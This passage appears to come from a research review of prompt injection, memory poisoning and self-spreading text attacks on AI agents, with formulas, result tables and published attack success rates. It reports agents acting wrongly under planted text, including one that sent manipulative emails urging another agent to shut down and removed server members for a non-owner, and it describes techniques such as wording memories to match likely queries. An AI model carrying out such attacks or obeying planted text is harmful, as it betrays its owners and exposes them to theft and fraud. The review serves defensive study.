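| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Thinking made both Qwen models safer and the Gemini and Nemotron models less safe. The Nemotron result is the most striking but is hard to interpret, because its 6% attack success rate without thinking could mean that the model resisted the attack or that it was too weak to carry it out. Weakness is a less likely explanation for Gemini, where attacks succeeded 62% of the time without thinking.

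To find out when an agent settles on following the planted text, the researchers compared repeated runs from the same situation. If s is the situation in which the agent first reads the text, p(s) the probability that it then complies, and ȳ the average compliance rate, the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed at that moment is

V = Varₛ[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ).

V is 1 if the agent always complies in some situations and never in others, and 0 if it is equally likely to comply in all of them. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. Whether the agent complied without thinking therefore depended almost entirely on the situation. When it did think, the same text in the same place could lead it to comply or not, depending on what it wrote next.

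The researchers then stopped the agent's reasoning partway and had it continue from that point several times. In the banking tasks where the outcome was still uncertain, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variation, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. So the written reasoning affected what the agent did, rather than only describing a choice it had already made. This is the best evidence that an agent's written conclusions carry a manipulation forward, but it applies only within one step, and the experiment did not test notes from earlier sessions.

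The agent's reasoning can look innocent even when it is about to comply with the attacker. In one banking run, the agent searched for last month's bill and decided that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It had not yet mentioned the planted text. In that run and all four continuations from the same point, the agent then changed the account password, as the attacker wanted. Noticing the text did not protect the agent either. The agent discussed it early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied, and in nearly half of those where it resisted.

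Jia and colleagues suggest that thinking matters most when the agent has to weigh two apparently legitimate requests. Their standard attack was disguised as a message from the user, and thinking lowered V by 0.25 in the banking tasks. When an attack openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, the agent had less to weigh, and thinking lowered V by only 0.06, although the agent reasoned for about as long. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

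In an earlier experiment, more reasoning helped a model resist prompt injections. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) varied how many tokens a model could spend on reasoning. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, resisted about 35% of injections with 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The paper attributes the gain to the model having more room to recognise and follow its directives. A model cut off after 100 tokens may also do badly because it never finishes reasoning. The experiment used a different dataset and varied the amount of reasoning instead of switching it on or off, so it does not contradict the rise for Gemini and Nemotron.

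Zhan and colleagues tried a different kind of reasoning, in which Llama 3 reviewed and corrected its own attempts. Llama 3 entered their circles of fake citations in 10% of runs with self-correction and 6% without. It followed references so rarely that the difference means little, and may only reflect more use of the tools.

More reasoning therefore does not consistently raise or lower an agent's resistance to manipulation. All these tests used small or older models, and the attacks in AgentDojo do not adapt to the agent.

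### More capable models

A more capable model might be better at understanding attacks or at carrying them out. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 40 long computer tasks, with text planted in places such as files, configuration settings and program output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. Higher-scoring models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but with only 19 models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance.

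The number of steps a model took on ordinary tasks was a better predictor of how often it fell for attacks, with a positive correlation of about 0.50. For any single model, however, attacks succeeded no more often on tasks that needed more steps, so longer exposure to outside text doesn't seem to explain the correlation. Perhaps models that work longer on a task are also more willing to follow up on whatever they find, but the study did not test that.

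Nguyen and colleagues also found that no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. Agents that resist mostly just carry on with the task, so the agent that explained its refusals to the researcher with the fake system update is not typical.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found only a weak relation between capability and robustness, in a public competition where participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest to attack, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini was one of only three models with thinking turned on, but the organisers did not also test it with thinking off, so its result can't be attributed to reasoning.

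Capability may affect the range of attacks an agent carries out more than the overall rate. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted text that takes effect only after a trigger in a later turn, using nine kinds of goal, including credential theft and financial fraud. The two most capable models carried out seven to nine kinds of attack. The Qwen models were vulnerable almost only to one kind, which involved access to Slack and worked at most 19% of the time. They often refused the others and identified the text as phishing, rather than failing for lack of skill.

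A wide range of successful attacks is still not amplification. In each of them, the agent did what the attacker had specified.

### What a direct measurement would need

Security tests usually check whether the agent reached the attacker's goal. The judges in the competition, for example, compared the agent's tool calls with a target action, and they scored a run the same whether the agent performed only that action or also took ten other harmful ones. Several tests record when an agent does less than the attacker wanted. Jia and colleagues found that 48% of one set of banking runs included an action with the attacker's details, such as a payment to the account the attacker specified, but only 34% achieved the full goal. They did not count actions beyond the goal.

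To measure amplification, researchers would have to write down before each run which actions the planted text asks for or implies. They would then record everything the agent does and repeat the run without the text, because agents also take odd or harmful steps when nobody is attacking them. For each action x outside the written list, let h(x) be the harm it does. The expected extra harm caused by the text is then

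A = Σ h(x) · [P(x | text) − P(x | no text)],

where P is the probability that the agent takes the action. A is zero if the text leads only to what it asked for, even when that is serious. Different people could disagree about what a text implies and how much harm an action does, so several judges would have to score these independently.

Each situation would also need many runs, because a single dramatic run, such as the email reset, may or may not be typical. Jia and colleagues found that in most of the tests with thinking on, two runs from the same situation agreed between 65% and 94% of the time.

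In a conversation, the agent's proposals and the outsider's approvals both contribute to the outcome, so a further comparison is needed. One could replay the email case up to Ash's question about the "nuclear" option and vary the answer. If Ash ran the reset when nobody replied, it would be responsible for the last step. If it ran the reset only after a "yes", planted text would be much less dangerous without someone there to reply. One could also remove Ash's notes from the replay, or replace them with true ones, to see whether its own conclusions made a difference.

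Nobody appears to have published such a measurement, though its parts exist separately. *Knowing When to Stop* counts unsafe actions that no one requested, but without an attacker. Jia and colleagues can replay an attack exactly, but they score only the agent's compliance with it.

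## How the influence lasts and spreads to other agents

Planted text can keep influencing an agent after the session ends if the agent saves something from it to persistent memory, such as a false fact, a rule or a link to an outside document.

A saved link gives the outsider more control than a saved fact or rule, which stays the same until someone edits it. Anyone who can edit the linked document can change what the agent reads without planting anything new. A non-owner in *Agents of Chaos* used a link this way.

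### A constitution with holidays

Shapira and colleagues describe how the non-owner proposed to Ash that they jointly write a constitution, a set of rules for managing Ash's Discord server. Ash agreed, and they kept the text in a GitHub Gist, an online file that the non-owner could edit. Ash saved a link to the Gist in its memory file.

The non-owner then added "holidays" with special instructions for Ash. On Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On Agents Holiday, it was to address different users in set styles, such as pirate slang. On Agents & Humans Relay Day, agents could talk only to humans and humans only to agents, and Ash could send professional emails on request without asking permission. Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have, but they report no comparison.

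When the non-owner asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the non-owner reworded the holiday, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons, and asked again. Ash eventually complied in every case. The study has no count of the rewordings, so neither figure is a success rate per attempt.

For Security Test Day, Ash sent six manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux shut down. The non-owner also added a table of banned members, with alleged offences such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash, as the server's owner, to enforce the bans. Ash removed members from the server, including some of the researchers. This was a partial takeover, since the non-owner had no administrative authority of his own.

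When other agents, including Jarvis, asked Ash about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules, although neither the non-owner nor the document had told it to. If Jarvis had saved the link, the non-owner could have influenced both agents with a single edit, but the study doesn't report that Jarvis followed the rules.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash was poor at asking why it followed its rules and at noticing that a non-owner was changing them. Ash could have checked for changes, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a Gist. The case shows that an outsider can use a document to keep control of an agent from one conversation to the next. It does not show that this control lasts for weeks or works without reminders, because the published logs of the proposal and the removals both date from 11 February, and the non-owner reminded Ash of each holiday.

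### How a false record gets into memory

Researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a version in which a user gives an agent a document and asks a question about it. The document also contains an unrelated rule about calendar events, which the agent saves to memory. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as a guest, which lets the attacker see the event's details.

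The saved item does not have to be phrased as a rule. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a network guide that presents re-entering one's password at a certain website as standard procedure. The agent stores this as network policy. Like the false diagnoses in server logs, the guide's text contains no command for a filter to find.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into writing, retrieval and use. Let M be the stored memories, U what the agent receives in the session with the attacker's document, and U′ what it receives in a later session. If W is the process that writes memories, R the process that retrieves them and G the model, then

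M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

M′ is the memory after the first session, and y is the agent's later response. The attack succeeds only if W stores the false memory, R retrieves it, and y then helps the attacker.

To get agents to store false memories, the researchers had one model draft a reusable text and another criticise its failures, over many rounds. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions when they came with the refined text, but only 2.5% when they came in a fake user review.

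The researchers measured the use of false memories separately by inserting them into the agent's memory and giving it new tasks. The table shows the results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in tests where the model controlled its own memory. The last column covers tasks related to the false memory.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
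| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always declined to store these memories, but it usually acted on them once they were in its memory. It apparently did not apply the caution it showed toward an outside document to what looked like its own notes. The full attack succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks, depending on the model. For some models, this is lower than expected from the separate rates of storing the memories and acting on them.

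Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so Claude's 24 out of 25 doesn't contradict its low rate in the table.

An attacker can also plant false reasoning without a document, by talking to an agent that other people use. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites one such attack, called MINJA. The agent stored the attacker's false reasoning in 98.2% of cases, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average when the agent later retrieved that reasoning for someone else. Systems that store only selected information can also be vulnerable. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive this selection and reports success rates of up to 95%.

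### What makes the record come back

Many memory systems retrieve only the records that seem relevant to the current request. In Pulipaka and colleagues' agent tests, a separate model selected the false memory for 94% to 98% of related tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. An attacker can improve the odds by rewording the memory to resemble what the user is likely to ask. If q₁, …, qₙ are likely requests, the attacker looks for a wording m that keeps the intended meaning and maximises

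(1/n) Σ sim(e(m), e(qᵢ)),

where e turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how close two such lists are. The attacker has to guess the user's requests but needs no access to the memory.

Other systems always put some or all of the stored material into the context, so the agent reads the false record every time. OpenClaw does this with the files that hold an agent's persona and operating instructions, which makes them an especially good place for an attacker to plant a rule.

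In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems by giving agents long sequences of ordinary tasks. They added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with attack texts refined for each memory system. The last column shows how often the retrieved material included a later copy or paraphrase of the attacker's text.

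| Memory system | Stored in the first task | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks in which the attacker's goal was met | Poisoned retrievals that included a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 37% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 52% |

Graphiti always stored the attacker's text but seldom retrieved it, because it returns extracted relations between facts rather than the original record. In one run the researchers inspected, the text was intact in storage, but the agent did not receive it.

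With A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19% of the first tasks, less than half the later rate. An owner who checks the agent's actions right after it reads a web page may therefore find nothing wrong, even though the agent will act on the page's text later.

These rates come from agents that started with empty memories. In longer sequences with a mix of task types, the attack faded in four of the systems but not in Letta, which keeps a core memory permanently in the context. More than 30 tasks later, agents using Letta still met the attacker's goal about 15% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero. They suggest that the existing memories kept the attacker's text out of the core memory. The other systems' rates also fell, to between 1.5% and 5.3%, but agents using Memora still met the attacker's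 goal at least once in 45% of the sequences.

### Notes that lose their source

When a program summarises or merges notes, it can keep a claim and drop its source. For example, "A supplier's website claims that the part is unsafe" becomes "The part is unsafe". The agent that reads the shorter note can't tell that the claim came from an outsider.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this "authority collapse". The term comes from a study that found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In that study, the resulting unauthorised actions disappeared when each memory was stored with a label showing how much authority its source had. This suggests that the missing source information caused the failures and that the agents could use it when they had it.

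Shah and Kathrotia also cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved instructions from it and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. A check on which sites may give the agent instructions is little use if the agent carries them between sites in its own notes.

An agent can add support for a false record by acting on it. If it follows a planted rule and then records what it did, its memory contains both the rule and an example of the rule in use. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make an attacker's instruction look like an established requirement. Their refined texts produced more copies and were more effective once retrieved, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by removing the copies.

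### Three agents, one of which reads the web

Suppose a company uses a team of three agents to order spare parts. Reader searches the web, Planner keeps the team's notes and assigns tasks, and Buyer places orders with the company's card. An attacker sets up an online shop and publishes a page claiming that a filter's manufacturer now sells only through that shop.

| Agent | What it receives | What it does | Relevant permission |
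|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The attacker's page | Reports that the filter is now sold only through the new shop | Open web pages |
| Planner | Reader's report | Saves the shop as the supplier and asks Buyer for twenty filters | Write notes and assign tasks |
| Buyer | Planner's request | Pays the attacker's shop and records the order | Use the company's card |

Only Reader has seen the page, so only Reader could notice that it looks new or contradicts the manufacturer's own site. Planner has a short report from Reader, and Buyer has an ordinary order. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes that one malicious page can affect other agents this way if they use another agent's summaries or carry out subtasks for that agent.

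Extra agents can catch the false claim, but they help much only if they often reject what earlier agents pass on. If Reader passes the claim on with probability a, Planner accepts the report with probability b and Buyer carries out the request with probability c, the first order goes through with probability abc. With a = 30% and b = c = 95%, that is about 27%, so Planner and Buyer barely reduce the risk. If Planner looked for a second source and accepted only 20% of such reports, the probability would fall to about 6%.

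Later orders are easier for the attacker to win because next month Planner may find the supplier in its notes without asking Reader. If Planner retrieves the note 90% of the time and Buyer still acts in 95% of those cases, each new order has about an 86% chance of going to the attacker.

### Why a fellow agent's message carries more weight

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models available in July 2025 would run a command from another agent that they had refused when it came from a document. The command installed remote-control malware on a test machine.

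| How the command reached the agent | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| In the user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| In a request from another agent, which had read the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did not run the command from the document, but they ran it when another agent asked.

The percentages are shares of models found vulnerable, not attack success rates. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. This generous rule affects the result less for requests between agents, because one wording worked on all 18 models. The most effective wording in a document worked on 78%.

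Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment also allows a simpler explanation. The agent with terminal access had the sole job of carrying out the other agent's instructions, so its developers had in effect told it to treat those messages as orders. It also received only the bare command, because the other agent had removed the urgent and suspicious text that surrounded it in the document. Placing the same bare command in a document would have helped to separate these explanations.

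A follow-up test shows that relaying a request can also weaken an attack. Three models had only a tool for checking whether a network address responds. When the attacker's text came from the user or a document, the agents added the malicious command to the address and ran both. When another agent passed the request on, the receiving agent took the address and ignored the rest. The attack worked again with a file-search tool that has a built-in option for running commands. Its success therefore depends on what the receiving agent can do as well as how much that agent trusts the sender.

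Records in an agent's memory may also have more influence when they come from other agents. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents that shares its name with the attack described earlier, found that false records shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Records from other agents or tools had more effect than those from users.

Agents often have good reason to accept what their colleagues tell them. In Shapira and colleagues' study, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Some of the advice failed on Mira's machine, but Mira tried each suggestion, reported what had gone wrong and got a working method. Agents would lose this help if they ignored their colleagues, but complete trust can lead them to accept false information, as Seymour Cash did with the forged board minutes it heard about from Claudius.

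### How the team's structure affects the attack

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025) tested teams of four agents in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. It ran 300 attack cases, 50 of which used indirect prompt injection, on ten models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the injections succeeded in 27.4% of cases when one agent planned the work and assigned it to the others, 51.8% when the agents chose who went next, and 56.4% when they took turns in a fixed order.

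A team with a central planner seems safer than one with fixed turns because its agents more often try to carry out the attack and fail. Such failures made up 69% of cases with a planner and 40% with fixed turns, while refusals averaged 3.6% in both. If the planner protects the team mainly by making harmful tasks harder to finish, a more capable team might lose that protection. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that a planner is a single point of failure.

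In a further test, one agent's instructions were rewritten to make it sabotage the team, and the sabotage succeeded in about 44% to 47% of cases, depending on the arrangement. Two agents instructed to work together towards a harmful goal succeeded much less often, partly because the test counted a success only when both finished their parts. Both tests start with agents that the attacker already controls, so they show what can happen after a takeover but not how likely a takeover is.

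### Text that passes itself on

Ash shared the constitution without being told to, but an attacker can also include instructions to spread the text. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a cycle with three stages:

1. An agent reads the attacker's text and writes it into the configuration file that loads at the start of every session.
2. When the agent restarts, it reads the file and carries out the instructions, using its own tools.
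3. It sends the text to other agents, which may write it into their own files.

Text that gets agents to copy it to other agents resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to two earlier demonstrations. Morris II showed that self-copying text could spread through applications built on language models, and Prompt Infection showed that it could pass between agents in direct messages. The 2026 work uses stored files to spread the text across different agent frameworks without any human action. An agent that keeps the text in a file can pass it on days after reading it.

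An attack with a low success rate can still spread. If each affected agent sends the text to k new agents, and each recipient stores it and passes it on with probability q, then each affected agent affects kq others on average. With k = 20 and q = 10%, the number of newly affected agents doubles each round. With k = 5 and the same q, it halves each round, and the text soon stops spreading. Real agents tend to contact the same colleagues repeatedly, so the number of new agents they reach would fall over time.

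### Deleting the record, fixing the source or rebuilding the agent

Deleting the false record works only if no copies remain. In Yang and colleagues' tests of A-MEM, 13% of poisoned retrievals contained only copies, so deleting the original would not have stopped them.

The information may also remain in the current session. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone. But the names were still in its context, and another researcher found that Ash could still identify the one who had complained. Ash had edited the files, but its owner would also have had to end the session to remove the names.

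Text can influence a model even after it has been removed from the context. To save time, the server running a model may keep the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, which are known as the KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on seven open-weight model families in which researchers undid some of an agent's steps but kept the cache. The discarded text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although it was no longer in the request to the model. Clearing and rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

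Fixing the source stops agents from picking up the false claim again, but it doesn't change what they have already saved. The constitution was an exception, because Ash had saved a link to it and reread the document each time. Deleting the holidays from the document would have removed them for every agent that used the link. But the non-owner could have put them back, so Ash's owner would also have needed to delete the link or replace it with a fixed copy.

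An owner can rebuild an agent by starting the same model again with clean files and an empty memory. This removes the agent's false notes but also its useful ones, and restoring the notes from a backup may bring the false ones back. Other agents may also resend the text that influenced the agent.

For the three agents that order spare parts, each remedy leaves something behind:

| Remedy | What it stops | How the false supplier could return |
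|---|---|---|
| Take down the attacker's page | Reader finding the claim there again | Planner still has its note |
| Delete Planner's note | Planner using that note | Reader finds the page again, or Planner sees the shop in Buyer's order history |
| Rebuild Planner | Planner using anything from its old memory | Reader or Buyer reports the same supplier, or a backup contains the note |

The owner would have to stop orders to the shop, correct the notes and order history of all three agents, and block the page before restarting them. This requires finding every note that came from the page, including those that no longer mention it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the agent's program record the source of each saved note in a log the agent can't edit, and keep that record through every summary and merge.

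## How often it works and how far it has gone in practice

Cleaning up after an attack takes a lot of work, so an owner will want to know how likely one is to succeed. In a test, researchers show an agent planted text many times and count how often the attack works. The resulting success rate doesn't measure the chance that anyone will attack. A demonstration on a commercial product shows that the product was vulnerable to at least one attack. A real attack shows what someone with a motive has done, but outsiders can rarely confirm the details.

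### Rates that the developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking agents. Dziemian and colleagues analysed one of these competitions. The benchmark replays attacks from the competitions against new models in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. The attacker's goals include stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. The main figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the goals.

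OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this figure as 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 (0.2% for a single attempt), 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for Sol, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

The two companies' figures for Sol differ by seven points, perhaps because they used different selections of attacks or different settings. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore not directly comparable, but each can be roughly compared with Sol's rate from the same company. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's results, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's, so Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better.

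Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, so the injection results don't show that it resists hostile instructions in general. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than those models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly in tasks where the agent operates a graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

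OpenAI's internal test shows a much larger improvement than Gray Swan's benchmark. In the test, an automated attacker tries to redirect the agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attempts, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its former level, compared with about a third on Gray Swan's benchmark. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI counts single attempts instead of sets of 15, as Gray Swan does. OpenAI also trained Astra against automated attackers of this kind, which probably made the internal test easier for it.

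Gray Swan's attacks may not be entirely new to the models either. Dziemian and colleagues share each model's attack data with its developer, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, which makes open models, used Gray Swan's prompt-injection tasks in training. Training on known attacks is sensible, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of how a model handles unknown ones.

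Another OpenAI test comes closer to the problem of agents influencing one another. An agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board, where other agents had supposedly left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so Sol's 52% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

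### An attacker that adapts

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when an attacker studies each failure and tries again, which a benchmark of stored attacks can't show. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses several tools for its user, and the attacker can add text to the result of the last tool call. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a specific blood pressure and heart rate in a health app. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the intended details.

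The researchers chose goals that were not overtly malicious. A model might refuse to steal a password because the task is plainly theft, yet still follow other instructions from the same text. Using harmless goals let the researchers test whether it follows such instructions at all. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless steps can cause harm in combination. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. This is a fair defence of the design, though the success rate for openly harmful goals would probably be lower.

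To find texts that worked, the researchers ran 16 attacking agents in teams of two. After each attempt, the agent saw the target's response and received a score. The agents could leave notes for their teammates and look up the best texts found so far. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The Gemini models ran without the defences that Google adds outside the model. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded.

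| Model attacked | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are recent open-weight models that do well on tests of general ability. Argon resisted far better than the others, but attacks still succeeded against it in a third of the scenarios. By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

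The result depends heavily on the attacker. In Kurakin and colleagues' main comparison, Google's three Flash models never broke Argon within 150 attempts, and Kimi K3 did so in about 3% of scenarios. Argon did better as an attacker, partly because it was good at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task and switched faster to whatever approach was working for the other attacking agents. The researchers ran it without safety classifiers, which might have stopped it from helping with an attack. An outsider who has to rely on an open model therefore has worse odds against Argon than the table suggests, at least until open models catch up.

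The attackers also received more feedback than someone emailing a stranger's assistant would. But attackers can often test their text on their own copy of a commercial agent, where they see everything it does, before using it on someone else's.

In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's outside defences on. The attacker, GLM-5.3, had up to 25 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in six, or 7.5%, compared with the 97% success rate against Gemini 3.6 Flash in the table. The difference can't be credited to the defences alone, because the attacker was weaker, had fewer attempts and mostly pursued openly malicious goals.

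Attack success rates near zero have not lasted long. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks had stopped working on new models by mid-2025, but that autumn researchers introduced adaptive attacks that worked. By autumn 2026, the best models resisted nearly all the attacks from Gray Swan's human competitors, but then the swarm of agents found new attacks that worked. A score near zero mainly shows that a test has become too easy for the models, although they did improve, since old attacks stopped working on them.

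### One attempt and a hundred attempts

By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a planted text with a 1% chance of working each time has this chance of working at least once in 100 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each attempt has a 1 in n chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts when n is large, because the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, is close to 1/e, or about 37%. A low success rate may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

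The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's success rates for 1, 10 and 100 strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The third column gives the rates expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the single-attempt rate. Comparing the two shows how far real attempts depart from independence.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent | If 37% of targets never gave way |
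|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Independence predicts almost certain success after 100 attempts, but more than a third of the attacks still failed. The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. An agent that has refused 50 attempts at a certain task has shown that this is probably one of the hard ones, so the next attempt has a less than average chance. If p is the success rate for a given target and E is the average over all targets, then

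1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ.

The left side is the real chance of at least one success in n attempts, and the right side is the chance calculated from the average rate. They are equal only if all targets are equally hard or there is just one attempt. The last column of the table assumes, as a simple example, that each attempt succeeds about 7.5% of the time against 63% of targets and never against the rest. This fits the measured rates closely, but three rates are too few to establish that the targets really fall into two such groups.

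Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who adapts can make later attempts better than earlier ones. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. If the chance of success had been the same on every attempt, the second figure would have been about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap may be random variation. In a clearer comparison from the same researchers, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when it started without stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios.

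Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the successful attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition also worked on other models. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours and across several model families. An attacker who has found an effective text after many attempts may therefore need only one attempt against a particular victim.

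The calculation is different for someone who publishes a page and doesn't care which agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of complying, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents run on the same model, their outcomes tend to be correlated, so the page might fail on almost all of them or work on thousands until the developer changes the model or someone takes the page down.

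Attack success rates can vary greatly depending on how researchers count attempts. Zou reports a 100% attack success rate for the earlier competition, but also one violation in every 25 chats (4%). The first figure presumably means that competitors eventually broke every agent they attacked.

### The same model under different conditions

On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, succeeded. In Anthropic's own tests of the model as a browser agent, the rate was 31.5% without the product's safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. With the safeguards on, it was 0.5%. The rate with safeguards should matter most to an owner who uses the finished product, but a developer who builds an agent on the bare model may not have those safeguards.

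How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of work. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Haiku 5.5's results suggest that smaller models are still vulnerable when they operate graphical interfaces.

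Safeguards can differ as much as models do. In an older test of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic found that its first set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Results reported "with safeguards" therefore depend on which safeguards were used, and a developer can change them without releasing a new model.

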